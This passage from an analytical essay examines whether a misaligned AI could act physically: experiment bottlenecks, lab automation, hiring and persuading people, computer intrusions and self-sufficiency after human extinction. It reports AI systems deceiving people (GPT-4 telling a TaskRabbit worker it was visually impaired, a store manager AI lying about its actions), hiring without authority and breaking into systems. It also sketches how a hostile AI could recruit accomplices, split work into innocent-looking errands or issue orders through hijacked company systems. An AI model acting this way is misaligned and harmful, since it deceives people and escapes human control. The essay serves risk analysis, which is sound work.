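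Space probes are another example. Because a failed probe costs so much, engineers design it carefully and include instruments they can later use for experiments nobody had thought of at launch. Probes often work on the first attempt, but the laws of motion they travel under are extremely well understood, and engineers test the parts on the ground before launch. An AI designing an unfamiliar kind of molecular machine would have much less established knowledge and fewer test results to start from.

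The best example is Einstein. Astronomers tested his theory of general relativity on new data in 1919, when they photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that its gravity bent their light as he had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares count that as an eight-year wait. But careful thinkers already had good reason to believe the theory, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. This at least partly answers Kelly's remark about the collider, because Einstein found new physics by thinking well enough about old data.

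The example may not apply well to biology. One law of gravity covers every planet, and astronomers had been recording their positions for centuries. A cell has thousands of kinds of protein, and the details of each are largely accidents of evolution. An AI could not work out a detail by reasoning if it has left no trace in the existing data.

Preparing for every possibility also gets harder as the number of uncertain questions grows. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that GPS satellites carried two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without, so the engineers did not have to be sure which was right. That works for one uncertain question, but a device that depended on 20 such yes-or-no questions would have to cope with about a million combinations, unless a single design could tolerate many of them at once.

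### The falling apple

Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about existing data in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In the story, people decode a transmission that arrives at one bit per second. After about five hours they notice that the pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits. They split the message into groups of 32 bits and guess that it is a picture, but the guess doesn't quite fit. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, the moral is that Einstein used evidence better than other physicists did but still wasted most of it.

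In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal examined this claim and concluded that a mind with only those frames would have no reason to consider general relativity, because simpler physics would explain everything it had seen. Newton's law of gravity also takes far fewer symbols to write down than Einstein's equations and is much easier to compute.

A rough calculation supports titotal. Any three positions at equal intervals fit a constant acceleration exactly, so three frames aren't enough to test whether the acceleration is constant. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are roughly one part in a billion. A picture 1,000 pixels high shows positions to about one part in a thousand, which is roughly a million times too coarse to detect those corrections.

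Defenders of the claim reply that the frames contain more than a moving blob. The colors, and the existence of apples and cameras, depend on physics that Newton did not have. A mind that can consider millions of hypotheses might well include the right one. But engineering requires knowing which hypothesis is right, and the frames give very little help with that.

Whether an AI could work out relativity from three frames of a falling apple matters less than the attention it has received would suggest, because a real AI could read about relativity and would have far more data. Its difficulty would be that, although the laws governing ordinary matter fit on a postcard, working out their consequences can take an infeasible amount of computation. An exact description of 300 interacting particles that each have two possible states takes 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe.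 Approximations often need far less computation, but to find out whether one is good enough for a new molecule, someone usually has to make the molecule and measure it.

### Nanomachines and the limits of prediction

The self-replicating nanomachines in Yudkowsky's scenarios are a hard case for the view that an AI could do without experiments, because nobody has built one. Bacteria copy themselves, so physics permits microscopic machines that do. Yudkowsky's machines would be stronger, made of diamond-like material. The blogger who examined the falling apple also reviewed research on such machines in 2023, and found a good deal of simulation but no laboratory demonstration of the basic step of building diamond a few atoms at a time.

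Simulation is least reliable for tiny parts that touch and slide, because the common ways of simulating molecules leave out or crudely approximate van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighboring molecules, which matter a great deal for such parts. A program can then give a precise but wrong answer, with nothing in the output to show the error. But an AI would need only one design that worked, and it could choose materials whose behavior is easy to predict, as human engineers do. We don't know whether such a design exists or whether anyone could find it without a laboratory.

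People who forecast the effects of AI have done little to find out whether an AI could learn what it needs without running its own experiments. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will quickly get much better once it automates AI research. But the prediction also depends on how hard the technologies are to develop, which almost nobody has tried to estimate. Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, specifying what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanomachines in a few years, smarter ones surely could too.

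Such estimates are possible in principle. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel. But his calculation did not produce a working rocket. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, after a great many test firings.

Chaos also limits prediction, as the researcher Jeffrey Heninger has stressed. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so no amount of intelligence can forecast the system's behavior far ahead. Suppose the error in a pinball's position grows fivefold at every bounce. Someone who knew the starting position to within the width of an atom would be wrong by more than two centimeters after 12 bounces. A measurement a thousand times finer would delay an error of that size by only about four bounces.

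The unpredictability of chaotic systems is a sound argument against a long plan that has to unfold exactly as foreseen, but it is less of an obstacle to engineering. Nobody can predict the swirls of turbulent water in a pipe, yet the tap works reliably because the swirls stay within limits the pipe can handle. An agent can also watch a chaotic process and keep correcting course, which requires feedback from the world but no long forecast.

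In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei lists chaos among the limits on the returns to intelligence, along with the speed of the outside world, missing data, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these over time, and he thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. By the table above, in a field where experiments take 90% of the time, that tenfold speed-up would require cutting experiment time to about a tenth, even if thinking were almost instantaneous. Amodei is one of the most optimistic people in the field about AI and biology, but his forecast still leaves years in which people might notice what an AI was doing.

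### Where a computer can check the answer

An AI working in mathematics has almost no experiments to wait for. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that no method could solve a certain basic logic problem in less than exponential time. Anthropic also published a refutation, and an internal Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input.

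The second result should worry anyone who relies on expert opinion about what is impossible. Computer scientists had based many other results on the assumption, and it was false. Discovering this didn't require an experiment, only someone able to think of the answer.

However, both results come from mathematics, where p is close to 1. A program can try an idea, learn within moments whether it works and try again, millions of times if necessary. No comparable automatic check exists for a new organism or material. The results are therefore excellent evidence of how well AI can now think, but a poor guide to how much of the remaining work thinking can replace.

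### AI research

Experiments on AI systems run on computers but still take time and chips. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that developers can test an automated AI researcher entirely on a computer, whereas they have to test a better robot in the physical world, which is expensive. AI research should therefore speed up sooner than robotics or biology.

Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI until 2024, thinks chips will still hold it back. He says that even in 2024, a shortage of chips limited OpenAI's research more than a shortage of researchers did. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian article about a podcast interview with him, also describes an argument he calls simply wrong, that progress doubles if AI does half of the researchers' work, goes ten times faster at 90%, and a hundred times faster at 99%. These speedups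 equal 1/(1 − p), the ceiling in the shopping formula.

McGrew estimates that laboratories now get about 35% of the discoveries they could get from their chips. Full automation might raise this to 90%, a jump about as big as the one from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o3. Going from 90% to 99% would change little. If progress is proportional to how well a laboratory uses its chips, the jump to 90% would speed it up by a factor of about 2.6, and without more hardware the total speed-up could never exceed 2.9. McGrew now runs Arda, a start-up that automates factories, so he has a commercial interest in the view that the physical world is the hard part. But he also knows from experience what limited OpenAI.

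Economists describe this disagreement with a more general formula. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, L the amount of research labor and a the weight given to computing. Output is then

(aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explains that a negative ρ means a hard bottleneck: with computing power fixed, extra labor can raise output only up to a ceiling. If K and L both start at 1 and a is one half, the ceiling is twice the starting output when ρ is −1, which is exactly the shopping formula with p at one half. When ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times the starting output. A modest disagreement about ρ is therefore a very large disagreement about what automated researchers could achieve.

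Evidence from 2026 rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck so far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that extra labor has made research about twice as fast without a shortage of computing power. He adds that computing power could still become a limit somewhat later, which he always considered the more plausible form of the objection. A doubling is also below McGrew's figure of 2.6.

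Another finding looks harder to reconcile with McGrew. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed these figures for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training. Their prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

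In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of computing power came into use together. The figures therefore don't establish that AI had become seven times better at improving itself. If that explanation is right, they support McGrew, since more hardware helped end the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measure ignores everything that happens after pretraining, so it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though the later model was far more useful. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*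 (2026), a Swedish news report, two broader indexes of capability show no such break.

McGrew may be right that chips will limit the speed of AI research, but nobody has yet observed this limit. It would also be a poor reason to feel safe for long, because companies keep adding chips.

### Skills that need contact with the world

Faster AI research would matter less here if it produced systems that were brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else. Tom Reed expects roughly this outcome in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that nobody has recorded the steps for most tasks. The internet has an enormous amount of working code, but mostly commentary on tasks like negotiating with an armed group or choosing between drone designs in a war. Learning those tasks from commentary is like training a chess program on articles about chess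 rather than on games.

Reed doesn't think simulation can replace real experiments, because an AI shut in a data center could not tell whether its practice was making it better. He cites a popular test of software repair in which the programs' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. He also argues that for some tasks the data do not exist until the AI acts and people respond. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan has no predictive value by about the fifth minute.

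This extends Kelly's argument from cells to people, and it is a good reason to doubt that an AI could become a superhuman strategist inside a sealed building. But AI companies sell their models to businesses, where the models get practice at an ever wider range of work. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive by this slower route and says the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

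The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Reed cites as holding a version of his view, came to expect superintelligence much sooner over the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. After watching AI's progress in fields with checkable answers, he now expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. That inference assumes that skill in checkable fields carries over to the others. Reed disputes this assumption, and the mathematics results can't settle it.

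### Where someone has to test matter

Protein design shows more directly how far reasoning can go before laboratory work is needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, work usually done by specialized biology models. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound their target, with at least one success for every target. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, had reported a 19% success rate. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialized models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

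The models did better at changing antibodies that already worked. When they rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. They also altered fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of the 272 altered versions still bound.

Even an 11% success rate is useful, because a laboratory can test 20 designs in the time it takes to test one. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this time saving when they recommend running many tests in parallel.

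The figures also show why an untested design for something complicated would probably fail. If a device needs ten new parts to work together, and each has a 70% chance of working, the device has a 3% chance of working the first time. If each part were only as likely to work as a protein from the first batch, the chance would be about one in four billion. A designer who can test each part separately needs only a few dozen attempts at each, so laboratory access would make an otherwise hopeless project routine. If each part were 99% reliable, the device would work nine times out of ten without any testing. But binding is among the simplest protein functions to design, and nobody has shown anything close to 99% reliability for a new molecular machine.

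Automated laboratories could shorten the remaining tests, and AI has directed some of these laboratories for several years. In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and wrote the instructions for the laboratory machines. People carried the sample plates between machines. In the same year, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran for 17 days, with robots mixing and heating powders, and its makers reported 41 new materials from 58 attempts. Other chemists disputed whether any of the materials were new, because they did not trust the software's analysis of the results.

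In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design about 36,000 reactions over six rounds in a remotely operated laboratory. GPT-5 cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%. People still handled reagents and improved some of the procedures.

The experiments fit 36,000 reactions into six rounds, which suggests that running large rounds can greatly reduce how many are needed, and it is the number of rounds that takes calendar time. They also required thousands of physical samples on equipment that people stock, repair and supervise. An AI that wanted such a laboratory for its own purposes would have to keep those people working without their understanding what the samples were for, or find others who would not ask.

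## Whether an AI could get people and computers to act for it

The usual reply to the objection that an AI has no hands is that people, or machines already connected to a network, could do the physical work for it. This is partly right, since the head of a construction company can put up a tower without laying any bricks herself. But she has a budget, legal standing and employees who expect instructions from her. An AI working against its owners would have to get these some other way.

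Human intermediaries are people who carry out physical steps for an AI, knowingly or not. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists several ways AIs could recruit them, including manipulation, blackmail and sincere promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better.

To get people and computers to act for it, an AI would need money, the ability to persuade, instructions good enough for people without the relevant skills to follow, and access to computer systems. It could partly make up for weakness in one of these with strength in another. For example, someone it persuades may work without pay, and a stolen password can be more useful than a bribe.

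### Money and hired workers

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could hire someone to get it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 gave the job to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, if he was dealing with a robot. In the exchange published by Boing Boing (2023), the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then did the job.

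The researchers helped GPT-4 more than most retellings suggest. They set the task and, as *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* points out, supplied a debit card with $250 on it. They also suggested TaskRabbit and later had to remind the model that it could use a person. When GPT-4 encountered another CAPTCHA, it decided to give it to a second copy of itself, which would have had the same difficulty, and a researcher stepped in. But nobody told it to lie. The test is good evidence that a model could mislead a worker about who was hiring him, though it is weak evidence that the model could have devised the plan and obtained the money by itself.

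Running a business is a harder test, because it goes on for months and mistakes cost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude, called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money, sold tungsten cubes far below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

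Newer models and better tools improved the results. By late 2025, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared and the business had opened branches in New York and London, but the sums stayed small. A second AI, acting as chief executive, reported revenue of $2,649 in one message, against a quarterly target of $15,000. Staff could still trick both AIs. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. The chief executive did little to restrain Claudius, and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributes this to the two AIs being the same underlying model, with many of the same blind spots. The same problem applies to Karnofsky's large populations of copies, because one copy may not catch another's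 mistakes.

Claudius also needed a lot of help from people, who delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals. It had to check with a person before every purchase.

In spring 2026 Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, opened a San Francisco store with an AI manager called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also mismanaged their schedules and ordered far too much stock, including candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). According to the OECD's incident record, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna lied about what it had done and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.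 Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

So an AI can already recruit people for ongoing work, even if it can't manage them well. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and also provided the money and the lease. An AI acting in secret would need a front company or a person willing to sign on its behalf.

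### A market with more workers than work

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a site called RentAHuman. An agent can search for workers, post a task and pay for it without human help. More than 776,000 people have signed up, according to the platform's own count, cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

The site has far more workers than work. Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly listed there on February 20, which had attracted 50,953 applications. Requesters had marked only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job. The median pay was $25. Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $20 an hour, below the default rate of $50, and Futurism reports that he got no messages.

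The market had not changed much by the end of May, when YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, counted 779 tasks. Nearly all of them were on RentAHuman, and two rival sites were nearly empty. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the tasks. Almost half of the 779 involved doing something in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 names.

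The site's labels don't reliably show how many AIs are hiring. In February about a third of the tasks had arrived through software rather than the website, and the site labeled all of these "human" too. Some may have come from people using software to save time, but a worker on the site can't tell whether the employer is a person. Workers also see only the task, not its purpose, which Mehta and Deshkumar consider one of the main dangers. They wrote seven simple screening rules that would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks as suspicious, with one false alarm. These would stop crude abuse, but rules based on a task's wording can't catch an errand that is harmless by itself but serves a harmful purpose.

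An employer who can't visit the site also has to check whether the work was done. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of the tasks asked for a photo and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. A photo can confirm that a parcel has reached a doorstep, but it is much weaker evidence that someone did delicate laboratory work correctly.

The need to find willing people is therefore a weak barrier for an AI. But the AI agents of 2026 have not shown that they can combine many small jobs into something larger, and nearly all the money they have spent came from people who knew what they were paying for.

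### Persuasion

Lee doubted that an AI could recruit co-conspirators who would stay loyal for months. Most experiments have tested whether a short conversation changes an opinion, which is much easier. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The best combination of model, training and instructions moved them by an estimated 15.9 points. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

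In this study, models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual, often the focus of fears about AI persuasion, added less than a point. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

AI can now persuade people in text conversations better than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had weeks of notice, paid time to prepare and cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, while the AI moved them by about 14. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how quickly. Its typical reply had 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to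 write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This advantage may be smaller in a phone call, because speech is much slower than the AI's writing.

The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People's opinions are easy to change because holding an opinion doesn't commit them to anything. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In a test with the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.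 Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

These effects are large, but the petition experiments also give reason for caution about studies of opinion. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI mobilized supporters more than it persuaded opponents.

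In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot, but an AI with a hidden purpose would have to bring up its subject without arousing suspicion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 Americans. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary from person to person). A separate group had one open conversation on the subject at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have been equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

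Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had occasion to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. But that can't be the whole explanation. If the entire effect came from the other 60%, the average effect among them would be 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

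### From changing opinions to finding accomplices

Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email. Helping with a plan to kill people, or even with a serious crime, could send a person to prison, and it goes against almost everything they care about. No experiment has measured whether an AI could get people to do that, and no ethics board would allow one. We can't calculate the answer from an average shift of ten points on a scale.

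An AI could talk to millions of people and look for the few who were already angry, desperate or sympathetic, so it would not need to persuade the average person. The petition results suggest that these few would be the easiest to persuade to act. Terrorist groups already recruit such people over the internet.

The difficulty is that a search for accomplices also reaches people who would report it. Suppose that each person the AI approaches agrees to help with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. The expected number of accomplices before the first report is then

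a / r.

If one in 10,000 people would agree to help an AI and one in 100 would report it, the AI would recruit an average of 0.01 accomplices before the first report. Approaching more people doesn't help, because it brings more reports as well as more recruits. To average ten accomplices before the first report, the AI would have to find a group in which willing helpers were ten times as common as informers.

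These figures are only illustrative. The AI could improve its chances by choosing its targets well and starting with innocent favors, so that nobody heard anything worth reporting until they were already involved. A single report of a strange message may also achieve nothing, since people receive fraudulent messages every day and most are never investigated.

The effects in the experiments faded, which suggests that an AI would need more than a single brilliant conversation to keep a recruit. It could stay in contact with thousands of people at once for months at almost no cost, which few human recruiters can do. The study of covert persuasion found no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks, but this is weak evidence about sustained contact, because the people targeted averaged only two or three relevant conversations in that time, and many had none.

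Lee's doubts about accomplices who know what they are helping with therefore still look reasonable. They don't apply to people who don't know, because those people have nothing to report.

### Instructions for unskilled hands

A willing helper may still lack the skill to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI can make up for missing skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

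The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs of a benefit. On the easiest of the three tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of tasks they didn't finish. The researchers' best estimate from all the tasks combined was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

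The trial was too small to settle the main question because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but few people in either group did. The results for the core set of tasks are therefore compatible with any effect between AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. The results do rule out the large improvement that some people feared, in which a chatbot turns most beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months.

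Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much of laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which may be easier to pick up by watching someone's hands than by reading. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner had no way of noticing.

The result is less reassuring about an AI that directs a helper for its own ends. In the trial, the beginner was in charge and had to know what to ask. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, whereas an AI in charge could insist on a camera. It could also hire a trained technician instead of a student. But an AI would also have to arrange the laboratory, equipment and supplies, which the researchers provided, and combine the separate tasks into one project, which the trial left out.

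The trial used models from mid-2025, and models have since improved greatly in most measurable areas. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests overstated how much those models could help a beginner, but we can't infer from it how much a model from December 2026 would help.

AI has helped beginners more when the work was done on a computer. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to perform various tasks. The team with Claude got more done and worked faster than the team with only the internet. A single comparison between two teams proves little by itself. But the contrast with the biology trial makes sense, because much of the difficulty in controlling a robot is in the software, where a model can do the work itself instead of explaining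 it to someone.

### Computers and the machines they control

An AI that breaks into computer systems can act without persuading or paying anyone. It could steal money, read private messages, rent more hardware in someone else's name and operate whatever machines the systems control.

AI's abilities have grown most clearly in this area. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of the signatories sell security services, so they have an interest in the warning, but it followed real incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and another agent's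 breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

AI has also made progress in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and lets a computer check who sent an instruction. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used its AI to find improved attacks on two cryptographic methods. Neither attack affects systems in use. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

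Rival companies rarely keep a scientific result secret together, so their doing so here suggests that they take the findings seriously. A few cryptographic methods protect most of the world's communications, and a serious weakness in one of them could open many systems to attack at once. But such a weakness would not by itself give an AI control of a particular machine, and nobody outside the companies has seen enough to judge how much more it would need. An AI might also get into computers without one. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that known precautions would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. If they are right, the agents got in because someone had not taken those precautions.

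Taking over a computer gives an AI control of only the physical machines connected to it, and those machines can do only what they were built to do. A hijacked pump can stop or run too fast, but it can't repair a server or carry a box. The attacks on physical facilities that Lee asked about caused damage and delay but built nothing. To build something, an AI would need general-purpose robots or people.

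An AI that controlled an organization's computer systems could use them to direct the employees. Most employees get their instructions through a screen, and few check that a work order from the usual system really came from their manager. The AI could give them orders under the authority of an organization they already obey and pay them from the organization's accounts, without having to win their loyalty or explain itself.

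### Errands and long projects

An AI could get people to help unknowingly by splitting a project into errands that each look harmless. One honest person could rent a storeroom and another could sign for a delivery, and neither would have any reason to ask questions. Evidence from RentAHuman suggests that such people are easy to find and cost about $25 to hire.

Hiding the purpose of a job from the people doing it would hinder skilled work more than errands. People who know less about what a job is for are less able to notice a wrong part or improvise when something breaks, and Hotz's stories about suppliers and warped chips suggest that such problems are common in physical work. The AI would have to foresee each problem or hear about it in time from workers who don't know what counts as a problem. Anyone who understands a difficult experiment well enough to rescue it may also understand it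 well enough to ask what it is for.

Large institutions can get people to work on a project without telling them its purpose. Most of the workers at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, did not know that they were helping to make an atomic bomb. They did demanding work for as long as two years because they trusted their employer, accepted wartime secrecy and had supervisors on site who knew more than they did. An AI on a rented server would have none of these advantages. It could probably find hundreds of people to run errands, but it would struggle to find even a small team of experts who would work for it for a year and keep quiet about it. An AI that already managed a large company's research, or that generals relied on as they do in *AI 2027*, could get that work from people who thought they were just doing their jobs.

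## Whether AI could keep going without people

An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips would soon stop running. This is why RAND lists the ability to continue without human support among its four requirements for extinction.

An AI with goals that extend beyond human extinction has to be able to keep running without people. An AI without that ability might still try to kill everyone if its goals didn't depend on its own survival, or if it wrongly concluded that its machines could run without human help. It would have to succeed before the power failed.

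*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first they would only have to repair what already existed. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power plants. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with pollution from their own industry.

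The definition depends on deployment as well as capability. A model might be able to run the power grid through robots, but if people were still doing that work when they died, the robots would not be in place to take over.

In one respect, the definition of self-sufficiency is stricter than a hostile AI would need to meet. A system with a big enough stock of hardware could kill everyone first and learn to make chips before the stock ran out. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, about half would be left after six and a half years and 12% after 20. An AI that expected to restart the chip industry in five years might take that risk, while one that expected to need 30 would probably be killing itself. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks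 for them.

### Two forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee disagreed, and Asterisk magazine published their debate later that year as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

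Lee and Cotra disagree more about how long practical obstacles would slow AI down than about how clever it will become. Lee said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thinks it would lack the bodies. Once somebody has built a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry for more than a couple of years after the capabilities exist, because earlier systems will already have automated much of it by then.

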